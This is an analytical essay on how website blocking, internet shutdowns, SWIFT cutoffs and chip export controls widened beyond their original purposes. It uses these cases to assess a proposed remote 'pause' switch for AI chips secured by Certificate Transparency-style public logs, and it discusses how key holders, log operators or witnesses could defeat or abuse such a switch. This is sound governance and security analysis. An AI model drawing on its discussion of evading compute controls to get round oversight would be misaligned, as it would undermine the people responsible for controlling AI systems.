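Russia's parliament passed a law in July 2012 creating a national register of banned websites. The law took effect that November, and its stated purpose was to protect children. It let officials list pages without going to court if they contained child abuse images, instructions for making drugs or encouragement of suicide. The Russian Wikipedia closed for a day in protest, warning of wider censorship.

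A second law, in force from February 2014, let the prosecutor general order blocks on calls for riots, extremism or unauthorised protests, again without court approval. Six weeks later, during the annexation of Crimea, the authorities blocked three opposition news sites and opposition leader Alexei Navalny's blog. Blocking had expanded from child protection to political news in 16 months. In 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia also blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter.

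Parliament openly added political grounds for blocking, so nobody had to misread the child protection law to block political sites. Because of that earlier law, providers were already checking a state list and blocking whatever was on it. The government had been tightening its control since the mass protests of 2011 and 2012 and would probably have built a political filter anyway, but the child protection law let it start sooner.

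Judicial review came too late to help. In June 2020, six years after the blocks began, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that blocking the opposition sites had violated freedom of expression.

### Italy's Piracy Shield

No judge approves individual blocks under Italy's Piracy Shield, which began operating in February 2024 to stop illegal streams of live football. As Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues describe in *90th Minute*, rights-holders report an IP address or domain name to the platform, and the communications regulator, AGCOM, orders providers to block it within 30 minutes. The short deadline makes sense because a block is useless after the match has ended.

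The same research, summarised in APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025), found collateral damage to hundreds of legitimate services. In October 2024, a block disrupted Google Drive. Many errors occur because websites share addresses, and others because pirates rent an address briefly and move on, so its next user is blocked instead. One company found out it was blocked only when it lost email contact with its Italian customers. Pirates could evade the system by changing domain names or using a newer type of address that it did not filter.

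Italy amended the law that same month. Providers must now block addresses even if they are only "predominantly" used for illegal activity, according to a presentation by Sommese. Owners have five days to ask for a block to be lifted, but the list of blocks is secret, so a company could miss the deadline before it works out why its site has stopped loading.

AGCOM has since extended the system to other live broadcasts and film premieres. In January 2026 it fined the American internet company Cloudflare more than €14 million for refusing to apply the blocks to its DNS service.

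The need for speed explains why nobody reviews a block beforehand, but not why blocks have no clear end date. A block for a football match could end that night, so that it doesn't affect whoever uses the IP address next. A 2017 British court order for the Premier League applied only while matches were being broadcast, and the list of targets was reset every week. The league also had to keep returning to court. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, it obtained an order for each of the four seasons before July 2023. An emergency power over AI chips could likewise let officials act within minutes but make every action expire within days.

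### India's shutdown rules

Before 2017, Indian officials ordered internet shutdowns under a general law that lets magistrates respond to danger. New rules that year created a specific procedure, which the Supreme Court of India (2020) sets out in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*. The most senior home affairs official of the national or state government must normally give the order, with reasons. In unavoidable circumstances a less senior official can give it, but the order lapses unless the senior official confirms it within 24 hours. A committee of three officials from the government that ordered the shutdown must review each order within five working days.

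In August 2019 India's government cut off the internet in Jammu and Kashmir as it ended the region's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, a newspaper editor there, challenged the shutdown. The government argued that it lacked the technology to allow access to only some sites. The Supreme Court rejected this argument on 10 January 2020, because accepting it would give the government "a free pass" to impose a complete shutdown every time.

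The judges held that a shutdown must be the least restrictive measure available, and no wider or longer than necessary. Governments had to publish all their orders and review them every seven days, the Committee to Protect Journalists reported. But the court did not declare the Kashmir shutdown illegal and left that question to a committee, according to the Indian legal news site The Leaflet.

Service returned slowly. In parts of Jammu, phones could at first reach only essential sites, such as those of banks and government agencies. In May 2020 the Supreme Court of India (2020) considered a request to restore fast mobile internet and again sent the matter to a committee of officials. The whole region got fast mobile service back only in February 2021, eighteen months after the shutdown began.

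Compliance with the publication rule has been poor. India had 428 recorded shutdowns between 2020 and 2024, and *Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) reports that most of the state governments responsible still did not publish their orders. Without the order, people affected by a shutdown can hardly challenge the reasons for it in court.

In November 2024 the national government replaced the 2017 rules. The new rules require orders to be published and keep the 15-day limit on each order, introduced in 2020. Government officials still make up the review committees.

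### Shutdowns to stop cheating

Indian states have also used shutdowns to prevent cheating in exams. Rajasthan cut mobile internet in many areas during a teachers' exam in September 2021. Assam did so for four hours on each of two Sundays in August 2022, during tests for government jobs. Cheating is a problem in these exams, which can attract more than a million candidates. But a shutdown cuts off millions of people who are not taking the test, and searching candidates for phones would be less restrictive.

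India's time limits offer no protection against exam shutdowns. A four-hour shutdown ends long before the 24-hour confirmation or the five-day review is due, and the state can order another for the next exam. A limit on the total hours of shutdown per year would work better. An AI authority that could order only short pauses would need a similar limit to stop it from using repeated pauses to pressure the industry.

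Courts have sometimes blocked or restricted shutdowns. In March 2022, the Calcutta High Court suspended West Bengal's order to shut down the internet during school exams. In September 2024, the Gauhati High Court told Assam to restore broadband during an exam and to seek the court's permission before any similar shutdown. Both courts could act quickly because the exam dates were public and the shutdowns were impossible to hide.

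### Counting shutdowns worldwide

Access Now, a digital rights group, and its partners documented a record 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 shutdowns in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had the most, with at least 95, according to CADE's *Global internet shutdowns reach record high in 2025, report finds*. The Wire reports that 75 of the 2025 shutdowns continued into 2026. It also reports that only 28 countries had shutdowns in 2016.

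These totals depend on what counts as a shutdown. Access Now includes blocks on single platforms, such as a messaging service. The tracker behind the Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* recorded only 96 shutdowns in 14 countries between January 2025 and January 2026. Better monitoring could account for part of the 8 percent rise since 2023.

Iran cut off internet access for almost the entire country on 8 January 2026, during mass protests. Uganda suspended public internet access five days later, just before a presidential election. UNESCO warned that month that governments were increasingly shutting down the internet during protests, elections and crises (UN Geneva, 2026).

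Governments have shut down the internet even though doing so hurts their supporters as well as their opponents. This weakens Buterin's argument that the soft pause would be safer because it would stop everyone's chips equally. Key holders might accept a general pause to stop one rival. In Kashmir, the government also reduced the effects on itself by reopening its own websites first. Buterin's single signature would at least make such an exemption harder.

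### Which systems stayed narrow

| System | Original purpose | Later uses | Who chooses the targets | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Watch Foundation list, 2004 | Child abuse images | None | A specialist charity | None, but the list changes twice a day |
| British court orders, 2011 | Pirated films | Music, football, counterfeit goods, medicines | Judges, and since 2026 some companies | None at first, then often two years or less |
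| Russia's register, 2012 | Protecting children | Opposition news, social media | Officials and prosecutors | None |
| Piracy Shield, 2024 | Live football | Other live broadcasts, film premieres | Rights-holders, through the regulator | No clear limit |
| India's shutdown rules, 2017 | Public emergencies and public safety | Exams | Senior officials | 15 days since 2020 |

The charity's list is the only one that kept to its original purpose. The charity has a single task, and providers use its list voluntarily, so they could stop using it if the charity started listing other material. It has made mistakes, such as blocking a Wikipedia article over an album cover in 2008, but it reversed that decision within days.

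British courts allowed blocking for many more purposes, but they usually required evidence, notice and, later, an expiry date. These safeguards did more to correct errors and limit individual orders than to keep the system to one purpose. India had time limits and reviews on paper, but the officials who ordered shutdowns also controlled the reviews.

Five systems are too few to prove that any of these features caused restraint. The countries differ in many other ways, especially in how independent their courts are. Researchers and journalists also pay more attention to filters that expand than to those that stay limited to one purpose.

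The best comparison is within Britain, where the same companies applied both the charity's list and the court orders. TalkTalk, another large provider, used its child abuse filter for nothing else, but carried out copyright orders with equipment it had bought for parental controls. The charity's narrow task kept its list narrow, but could not stop a court from ordering providers to block other things. Similarly, a strict charter for the holders of an authorization key would not stop a government from ordering chipmakers to use the same off switch for another purpose.

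There is better evidence that existing equipment helped blocking spread, because Arnold gave the modest cost as one reason for granting the Newzbin2 order. But once a court had shown that it was willing to order blocks, providers had to carry them out even if that meant buying new equipment. In 2011 Sky, a rival of BT, spent a six-figure sum on a new system solely for copyright orders, although it already had a filter for child abuse images.

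## Financial and trade chokepoints

Some networks have a chokepoint, a node that many depend on and few control. A government with authority over a chokepoint can cut off a whole country, whereas a British court order requiring BT to block a website affects only BT's customers. Examples include the system that carries most of the world's payment messages and the supply of advanced AI chips. The chip supply already gives the United States a partial version of the power an off switch would provide.

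### Weaponized interdependence

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argued that global networks tend to concentrate power. Many scholars had expected globalization to spread it widely, because every country would depend on others. Suppose two messaging systems compete for banks, one with 400 members and the other with 100. A new bank can reach four times as many others through the larger system, so it joins that one, which gives the next bank even more reason to do the same. Once such a hub exists, a rival has to persuade many members to move at once.

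A government can use a hub in two ways. It can read what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. It can also deny others access to the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

To do either, a government needs legal or physical authority over the hub, and laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. The United States had both in finance. It could also make internet companies hand over data, but it had few tools for cutting other countries off because it had largely committed itself to keeping online business free of government control. It also thought an open internet served its interests, and it might abandon this restraint if it changed its mind.

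Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage a government can gain from its position in a network. A threat alone can give a government that advantage. An AI off switch could therefore put pressure on other countries even if nobody ever used it.

### SWIFT

American and European banks founded SWIFT in 1973, partly because they feared becoming dependent on a rival system owned by a New York bank. SWIFT carries the messages in which one bank tells another to make a payment, but it doesn't move the money itself. The founders put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. By 2016 SWIFT served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, according to Farrell and Newman.

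In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked for SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone operator. After September 11, the US Treasury demanded the records by subpoena, and SWIFT gave in. Refusing was especially hard because SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia. The Treasury used the records to trace terrorist financing, and SWIFT negotiated some limits, including an outside auditor. But one department had gained access to records of most international payments without a new law, and the public didn't learn of the programme until the New York Times revealed it in 2006.

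SWIFT later stopped sending messages between European banks to its American data centre, so the Treasury needed Europe's consent to keep receiving them. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 and approved a second, which took effect that August. Under it, Europol, the EU's police agency, checks that each American request is as narrow as possible. Analysts may search the data only if they already have a reason to link the subject to terrorism, and the Treasury must delete unused records within five years.

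Europol also receives leads from the programme, so it has an interest in approving requests. In 2011 its data protection supervisors found that the requests were too general to check properly, but that Europol had approved them anyway.

The agreement also requires regular joint reviews. The first, described in the European Commission's *Commission report on the joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2011), took place in February 2011. The sixth covered the three years to November 2021. The review teams include two European data protection authorities, but also the Treasury, which runs the programme (the European Commission's *On the joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022)). Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement* reports that the programme produced more than 58,000 leads for EU countries between 2019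 and 2021. The leads are evidence that the programme is useful, but they don't show whether the searches were justified. Both sides of the review benefit from the data, so neither has much reason to look for a fault that would stop the programme.

### Cutting off Iran and Russia

SWIFT first disconnected a country's banks on political orders in 2012. An American campaign group had accused it of helping Iran to pay for a nuclear weapons programme, and a US Senate committee had approved language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT. In March the EU's member governments, which were also worried about the programme, banned SWIFT from serving listed Iranian banks. SWIFT's chief executive called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented". Most of the banks regained access in early 2016, after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work.

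In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement and threatened to have Iranian banks cut off from SWIFT again. The EU objected, but SWIFT suspended key Iranian banks, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. The United States could get its way by threatening SWIFT, even though the company's location in Belgium had seemed to mean that Europe would have to agree too. An off switch that needs several signatures has a similar weakness if one government can threaten the signers.

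In February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the European Commission agreed to remove selected Russian banks from SWIFT. The EU's member governments passed the ban on 2 March, and SWIFT disconnected seven banks ten days later. It disconnected three more in June, including Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The EU left out Gazprombank, which handled payments for Russian gas.

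The EU's economic sanctions on Russia, including the SWIFT ban, lapse after six months unless every member government agrees to renew them. This is a real sunset clause, but it has the opposite weakness to the soft pause, since a single government can end the sanctions by refusing to renew them. In January 2025 Hungary withheld its consent until the EU gave it assurances about energy supplies.

Cutting off a country's banks was unprecedented in 2012, but in 2022 governments agreed on the step and enacted it in less than a week. Higgs's account of the ratchet would predict this, since officials had learned how to do it and had seen the financial system survive. But the trigger in 2022 was also much stronger. Some European politicians had proposed the same step after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, but governments declined.

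### Advanced chips

Ordinary export controls cover goods that leave a country. The United States also uses the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an AI chip and orders it from a factory in Taiwan. The chip never enters the United States, but the factory uses American machines, so it may need an American licence to deliver the order. These machines are a chokepoint because almost every advanced chip factory depends on them.

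The United States used a version of this rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. In October 2022 it applied the rule to advanced AI chips for China as a whole, with the stated aim of slowing China's military modernization. The controls then widened:

- In 2023, officials tightened the technical limits after Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for China, and required licences for dozens more countries.
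- In December 2024, they added the high-speed memory that AI chips need.
- In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for most of the world and capped many countries' purchases. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before most of it took effect.

Officials published each rule and opponents could object, so the expansion was open rather than function creep. Much of the expansion closed gaps that would have defeated the original purpose. The bargaining that began in 2025 is harder to defend on those grounds.

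In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for Nvidia to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits. It reversed that decision in July, which the commerce secretary linked to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such chips in China. In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent.

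American law forbids the government to charge fees for export licence applications, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In January 2026 the administration got around both rules by imposing a 25 percent import tariff on certain chips that pass through the United States on their way to buyers abroad. It also set security conditions, including independent testing and a limit on volume. However, the payment to the US Treasury does not reduce any danger in selling the chips to China. The administration was now using a power created for security as a bargaining tool and, as with the emergency tariffs, a source of income.

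### Location checks and alleged kill switches

Export controls have little effect on chips after delivery, and smugglers can take them to China through other countries. In May 2025 American legislators introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method is for a server to send the chip a message and time its reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server.

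Checking a chip's location only provides information, which is a small-scale example of the panopticon effect. If the chip also stops working when it fails the check, the same equipment becomes a chokepoint.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing the American proposals and claims that the company's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia replied a few days later that its chips have no kill switches or back doors and should never have them, because hackers could exploit them. In December it said it had developed location-checking software that customers could choose to install.

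The regulator published no evidence of a kill switch, and it had another reason to discourage purchases, since China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. But the concern was reasonable as a forecast, because a buyer can't easily inspect billions of transistors and legislators in the seller's country were openly discussing new controls. A government that wants other countries to accept an off switch would have to overcome this suspicion even if the switch applied equally to everyone.

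### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

International bodies would hold the keys in Buterin's soft pause, and such bodies also depend on chokepoints. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister. Neither Israel nor the United States is a member of the court, and both reject its authority over their citizens. In February 2025 Trump declared a national emergency over the court's actions and authorized sanctions on its staff. By the end of that year the United States had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors.

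The sanctions freeze any property these officials have in the United States and forbid Americans to provide them services. The chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. A French judge, Nicolas Guillou, said he lost accounts with American companies such as Amazon and PayPal, and that a travel site cancelled his hotel booking in France. Some European banks also avoid customers on the American sanctions list because they can't risk losing access to dollars. The court has since made plans to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

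A body that had to sign licences every week would be at least as exposed, because it would need computers, network connections, staff and a bank. A government that wanted to prolong a pause could sanction the officials of just one of the three bodies and wait for its signatures to stop. The threat of sanctions could also push officials into signing even when they thought a pause was necessary.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

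In 2026 the US government showed a suspicion like China's toward an American company, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. Anthropic had let the military use Claude on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, wanted a contract that permitted all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

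According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that the company was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential. When Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

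The government argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war if the company thought the military was crossing its red lines (The News' *Anthropic AI an unacceptable risk to military, US govt says*). Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no kill switch and could not see how the military used Claude (Axios' *Anthropic* (2026)). The government later backed away from its claim about access. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" a back door into deployed systems and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticism.

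Anthropic had to challenge a second designation, made under a different law from 2018, in Washington. Two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld it on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute in Lin's case concerned sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use.

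The majority accepted a company's ability to influence its own model before delivery as a security risk, even without a kill switch. At the hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas had suggested setting aside the worry about a kill switch, because the model would still be unpredictable (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). His opinion relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had stopped Claude from doing some tasks for government users. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad.

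The majority set motive aside and looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, objects that this turns a protection against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant hostile acts carried out by deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk simply for being willing to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable.

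A serious argument for the government's side is that commanders need to know a system will work in battle, whatever its maker thinks of the war. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, stresses the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. But the department could have dealt with that uncertainty by buying another model, as Anthropic's lawyer argued (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The 2018 law allows an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and the government answered that it had to act quickly.

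On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

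If the ruling stands, it creates a problem for the soft pause. A chip that stops when foreign or international bodies withhold a signature fits the majority's definition better than Claude does, because the chip is designed to deny use. A defence secretary could therefore exclude such chips from military systems and forbid contractors to use them in defence work. American procurement law might then create the military exemption that Buterin wanted to avoid.

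### Alternatives and overuse

Countries that fear a chokepoint try to build alternatives to it. Russia began developing its own bank messaging system in 2014, and China launched a payment system for its currency the following year. After the 2018 dispute over Iran, Britain, France and Germany set up a channel for trade that avoided the dollar. It completed a single transaction and closed in 2023. Farrell and Newman are probably right that established hubs are hard to replace in the short term, given that three rich countries achieved so little.

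Countries targeted by a chokepoint have a stronger motive than bystanders to reduce their dependence on it. In September 2025 a Chinese regulator reportedly told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Each order like this sends customers to Chinese chipmakers and reduces what the United States can cut off later.

Jack Lew, then US treasury secretary, warned in 2016 that overusing sanctions could drive business away from the American financial system. Farrell and Newman also warn against overuse. Restraint is difficult because the official who imposes a sanction benefits immediately, while the loss of business comes slowly and falls on their successors.

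A longer list of targets does not prove abuse. Russia had invaded a neighbour, and leaving its banks connected would have helped it pay for the war. Two fairer tests are whether the danger was as grave as in earlier cases and whether the measure ended when the danger did. The first cut-off of Iranian banks did well on the second test. The payments for chip licences fail both because they are not a response to any danger.

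### How a power over chips would differ

| | SWIFT ban on Russian banks | US chip export controls | Soft pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | All EU governments together | The US government | Three international bodies |
| Possible targets | Individual banks | Companies or countries | Every licensed chip at once |
| What stops | Payment messages | Future deliveries | Chips already in use |
| Cost to those who impose it | Some lost trade | Lost sales | Most of their own AI computing |
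| When it ends | After six months unless renewed | No fixed date | No fixed date |

The main reason to expect more restraint with the soft pause is that it would also hurt those who impose it. Cutting off Iranian banks did Americans very little harm, whereas a general pause would stop American data centres along with Chinese ones. But a country behind in AI might welcome a year in which its rivals made no progress, and so might a country with many chips outside the scheme.

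The soft pause would also reveal less than SWIFT does. If the key holders publish one signature for all devices, they don't learn who is running what. Licences tied to individual chips, or location checks, would give them a map of the world's AI computing, and judging by SWIFT's history, security agencies would ask to see it.

In another respect, the soft pause would be the more dangerous power. A country under export controls can keep using the chips it already has while it builds its own, but a soft pause would leave it only a week before those chips stopped working. Governments would therefore have a strong reason to avoid the trusted chip from the start, particularly if its makers and key holders were in countries that had already used other chokepoints against them.

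## Public logs of every use of a key

The US Treasury searched SWIFT's payment records for more than four years before a newspaper revealed it. If AI chips accepted only signatures that already appeared in a public log, the holders of the authorization key would find it much harder to license someone in secret. Websites have worked under a similar rule since 2018, which provides good evidence of what such a log can reveal. But an off switch works by withholding signatures, which a log records less well than issuing them.

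### Hashes and Merkle trees

A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, often 32 bytes, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, so anyone who keeps the hash of a log can later check whether a copy is identical to the original. But the check requires downloading the whole log, and the hash changes whenever the log grows.

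A Merkle tree avoids both problems by combining hashes in pairs. Suppose a log has eight entries, with hashes A to H. The operator joins A and B and hashes the result to get AB, then does the same for the other pairs. The operator repeats this with the new hashes until only one, the root, is left. The root depends on every entry.

```
                 root
           /              \
        ABCD              EFGH
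       /    \            /    \
     AB      CD        EF      GH
    /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
   A    B  C    D    E    F  G    H
```

An inclusion proof lets a reader check that an entry is in the log without downloading the rest. For the third entry, the proof consists of the three hashes D, AB and EFGH. The reader hashes the entry to get C, combines C with D to get CD, combines AB with CD to get ABCD, and combines ABCD with EFGH. If the result matches the root, the entry is in the log. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so 20 hashes are enough for a million entries.

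A consistency proof lets a reader check that the operator has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose a reader saved the root when the log had six entries, A to F, so that the root was the hash of ABCD and EF. After adding entries G and H, the operator sends the reader ABCD, EF and GH. The reader hashes ABCD with EF and checks that the result matches the saved root. The reader then hashes EF with GH, hashes ABCD with that result, and checks the final hash against the new root. If the operator had secretly changed the third entry, ABCD would be different and at least one check would fail.

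*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives the exact rules, including those for trees whose size is not a power of two. The operator also signs each root, so it can't later deny having published it.

### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest operator can pass all these checks by showing different logs to different readers, which is called a split view. During a pause, the public might see a log whose eighth entry is a refusal to sign, while one favoured data centre receives a log whose eighth entry is a signature that lets its chips run. Both logs are valid trees with valid proofs. If readers of the two logs compared roots, they would have evidence of fraud, because the operator would have signed two different roots for the same log size. But *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) points out that a reader who hears only from the operator can't detect a split view.

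One remedy is gossip, in which readers exchange the roots they have seen. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) proposes that routers collect the roots passing through them. Gossip usually exposes a split view only after somebody has relied on it, and it would be little help to a chip whose owner controls every message it receives.

Witnesses can stop the fraud earlier. A witness is an independent server that remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Readers then reject any root without enough witness signatures. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) notes that this protects readers even if an attacker has cut them off from honest log servers. A chip in a hostile data centre would be cut off in this way.

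Requiring more witnesses to sign each root makes fraud harder but obstruction easier. If a chip needs signatures from seven of ten witnesses, two conflicting roots need 14 signatures between them, so at least four witnesses would have to sign both. But any four could also stop every chip by refusing to sign. If the chip needs nine of ten, at least eight dishonest witnesses would have to sign both roots, but any two witnesses could stop the chips. This power makes the witnesses a second set of key holders.

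An operator could still publish a root and withhold one of the entries beneath it, because a witness doesn't need to see the entries. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes a stronger kind of witness called a mirror, which also publishes a full copy of the log. Mirrors cost more to run, but a log of weekly signatures would be so small that every witness could be a mirror.

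### From DigiNotar to a browser rule

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to check that the public key it receives belongs to the bank. It relies on a certificate signed by a company called a certificate authority. In 2014, browsers trusted several hundred of these authorities, and any of them could sign a certificate for any website, so an attacker who broke into the weakest one could impersonate any website.

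This happened in 2011 to DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Laurie recounts in *Certificate Transparency* that in August an attacker used a false certificate to intercept the connections of users in Iran. DigiNotar had known about the break-in since at least 19 July. Investigators found at least 531 false certificates, but DigiNotar had not kept records of them all, so the full number may never be known. The company went bankrupt in September. The Dutch government had also used DigiNotar's certificates, so when browsers stopped trusting them, people in the Netherlands could not buy or sell cars or clear customs electronically.

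That November, in *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability*, the Google engineers Laurie and Langley (2011) proposed a public log of certificates. They wanted to make it impossible, or at least very difficult, to issue a certificate without the website owner's knowledge. Every certificate would come with a proof that it was in the log.

Certificate authorities objected because synchronising copies of a log in different places could delay a certificate by hours or days. In the final system, Certificate Transparency, the log operator instead signs a promise to add the certificate within a set time. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling calculate that this could leave a false certificate in use for up to twice that time before anyone could find it in the log.

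Browser makers introduced the requirement gradually. Chrome applied it in January 2015 to "extended validation" certificates, for which authorities check the owner's identity more thoroughly, and in April 2018 to all new certificates. According to DigiCert, a certificate authority, Apple followed that October. Firefox has enforced the rule on desktop computers since February 2025, as Keeler (2025) announced in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*. An authority can still issue an unlogged certificate, but most people's browsers will reject it.

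### How the logs caught Symantec

In September 2015 Google found an unrequested certificate for google.com in the logs. Thawte, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec, had issued it three days earlier. Symantec said it had issued the certificate only for testing, according to SecurityWeek. EFF called this the first time Certificate Transparency had exposed a false certificate of this kind.

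Symantec investigated and reported 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Google's engineers then found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). This is strong evidence for public logs, because they let outsiders correct Symantec's account without a subpoena or a leak.

Chrome responded by requiring Symantec to log all its new certificates, two years before other authorities had to. In March 2017 Google announced that it would gradually stop trusting Symantec's existing certificates, after concluding that the company had wrongly issued at least 30,000 (CircleID, 2017). Symantec strongly objected. It sold its certificate business to DigiCert later that year, and Chrome stopped trusting the old certificates in 2018.

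Google could punish Symantec because websites could buy certificates elsewhere and Chrome could update its list of trusted authorities. The holder of an authorization key would be much harder to replace if the matching public key were built into millions of chips. People might discover the holder's misconduct from a log and still have to depend on that holder.

Someone also has to read the log. In 2023 an attacker intercepted the traffic of jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service, with certificates that appeared correctly in the public logs. The service's operators noticed only months later, when one of the certificates expired.

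In July 2026, a single Certificate Transparency log run by Cloudflare held 5.5 billion entries and was growing by about 610,000 an hour. Across all logs, certificate authorities recorded 10.94 billion certificates in the first quarter of the year, according to TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). The newest type of log usually publishes an entry within a minute (reply to Valsorda, 2026, in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*).

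### A licence with proof of publication

Under the design by Benjamin and colleagues, an authority must add a certificate to its log before anyone can use the certificate, which contains an inclusion proof and signatures from the authority and the witnesses. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) says that no one can issue such a certificate without including it in a public tree. Google is testing the design with Cloudflare and plans to bring in the first public operators in early 2027.

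An AI chip could apply the same rule to Buterin's weekly signatures:

1. The three international bodies sign the week's permission and send it to the log.
2. The log's operator adds the entry and signs the new root.
3. The witnesses check that the operator has only added entries, and sign the root as well.
4. The chip's owner downloads the permission, the inclusion proof and the signed root.
5. The chip recomputes the root from the proof, checks all the signatures and continues to run.

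The chip can require full proof that a permission has been published, because a weekly permission can wait a few minutes for publication. Browsers accept a promise of publication instead. Like the blockchain proof that Buterin suggests, the chip's rule would make secret exemptions nearly useless, because every other owner could download the published permission and use it to restart their own chips.

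The rule would also help reveal the use of stolen keys. A thief with copies of all three keys could sign a permission, but the chips would not accept it until it appeared in the log, where the real key holders would see an entry they had not made. DigiNotar, by contrast, never had a complete list of the certificates its attacker had created.

Requiring a log entry has two drawbacks. The log's operator could stop every chip by refusing to add an entry, so the chips should accept proofs from any of several logs, and people would then have to monitor them all. The chips would also need more complicated circuits, because every security block in Petrie's design would have to check hashes and witness signatures too. A single checking circuit for the whole chip would be simpler but easier to defeat.

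### The size of the proofs

Buterin's scheme would produce 52 entries a year, and licences for individual chips would produce far more. To estimate how often a nonce might repeat, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licences per block per day, or two billion licences a day. Over five years that makes about 3.65 trillion, though Petrie's paper has 36 trillion. The error doesn't affect his conclusion that a repeat is extremely unlikely.

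In the table, each hash takes 32 bytes.

| What the log records | Entries | Hashes in a proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signature a week for a year | 52 | 6 | 192 bytes |
| One signature a week for ten years | 520 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| Two licences per chip for one day | 2 million | 21 | 672 bytes |
| Two licences per block for one day | 2 billion | 31 | 992 bytes |
| Two licences per block for five years | 3.65 trillion | 42 | 1,344 bytes |

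Even the largest proof would fit in a short email, but the signatures could take up more space. Benjamin and colleagues put a current signature at 64 bytes and one designed to resist quantum computers at 2,420 bytes. Ten signatures, three from the international bodies and seven from witnesses, would take 640 bytes with the current type and about 24 kilobytes with the quantum-resistant type.

Storing and monitoring the log would be harder than sending the proofs. Two billion entries a day is about 16 times as many as all the world's certificate authorities together logged a day in early 2026. Combining each chip's thousand requests into one entry would reduce this to two million a day, which one of today's logs could easily handle.

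### A pause leaves no entry

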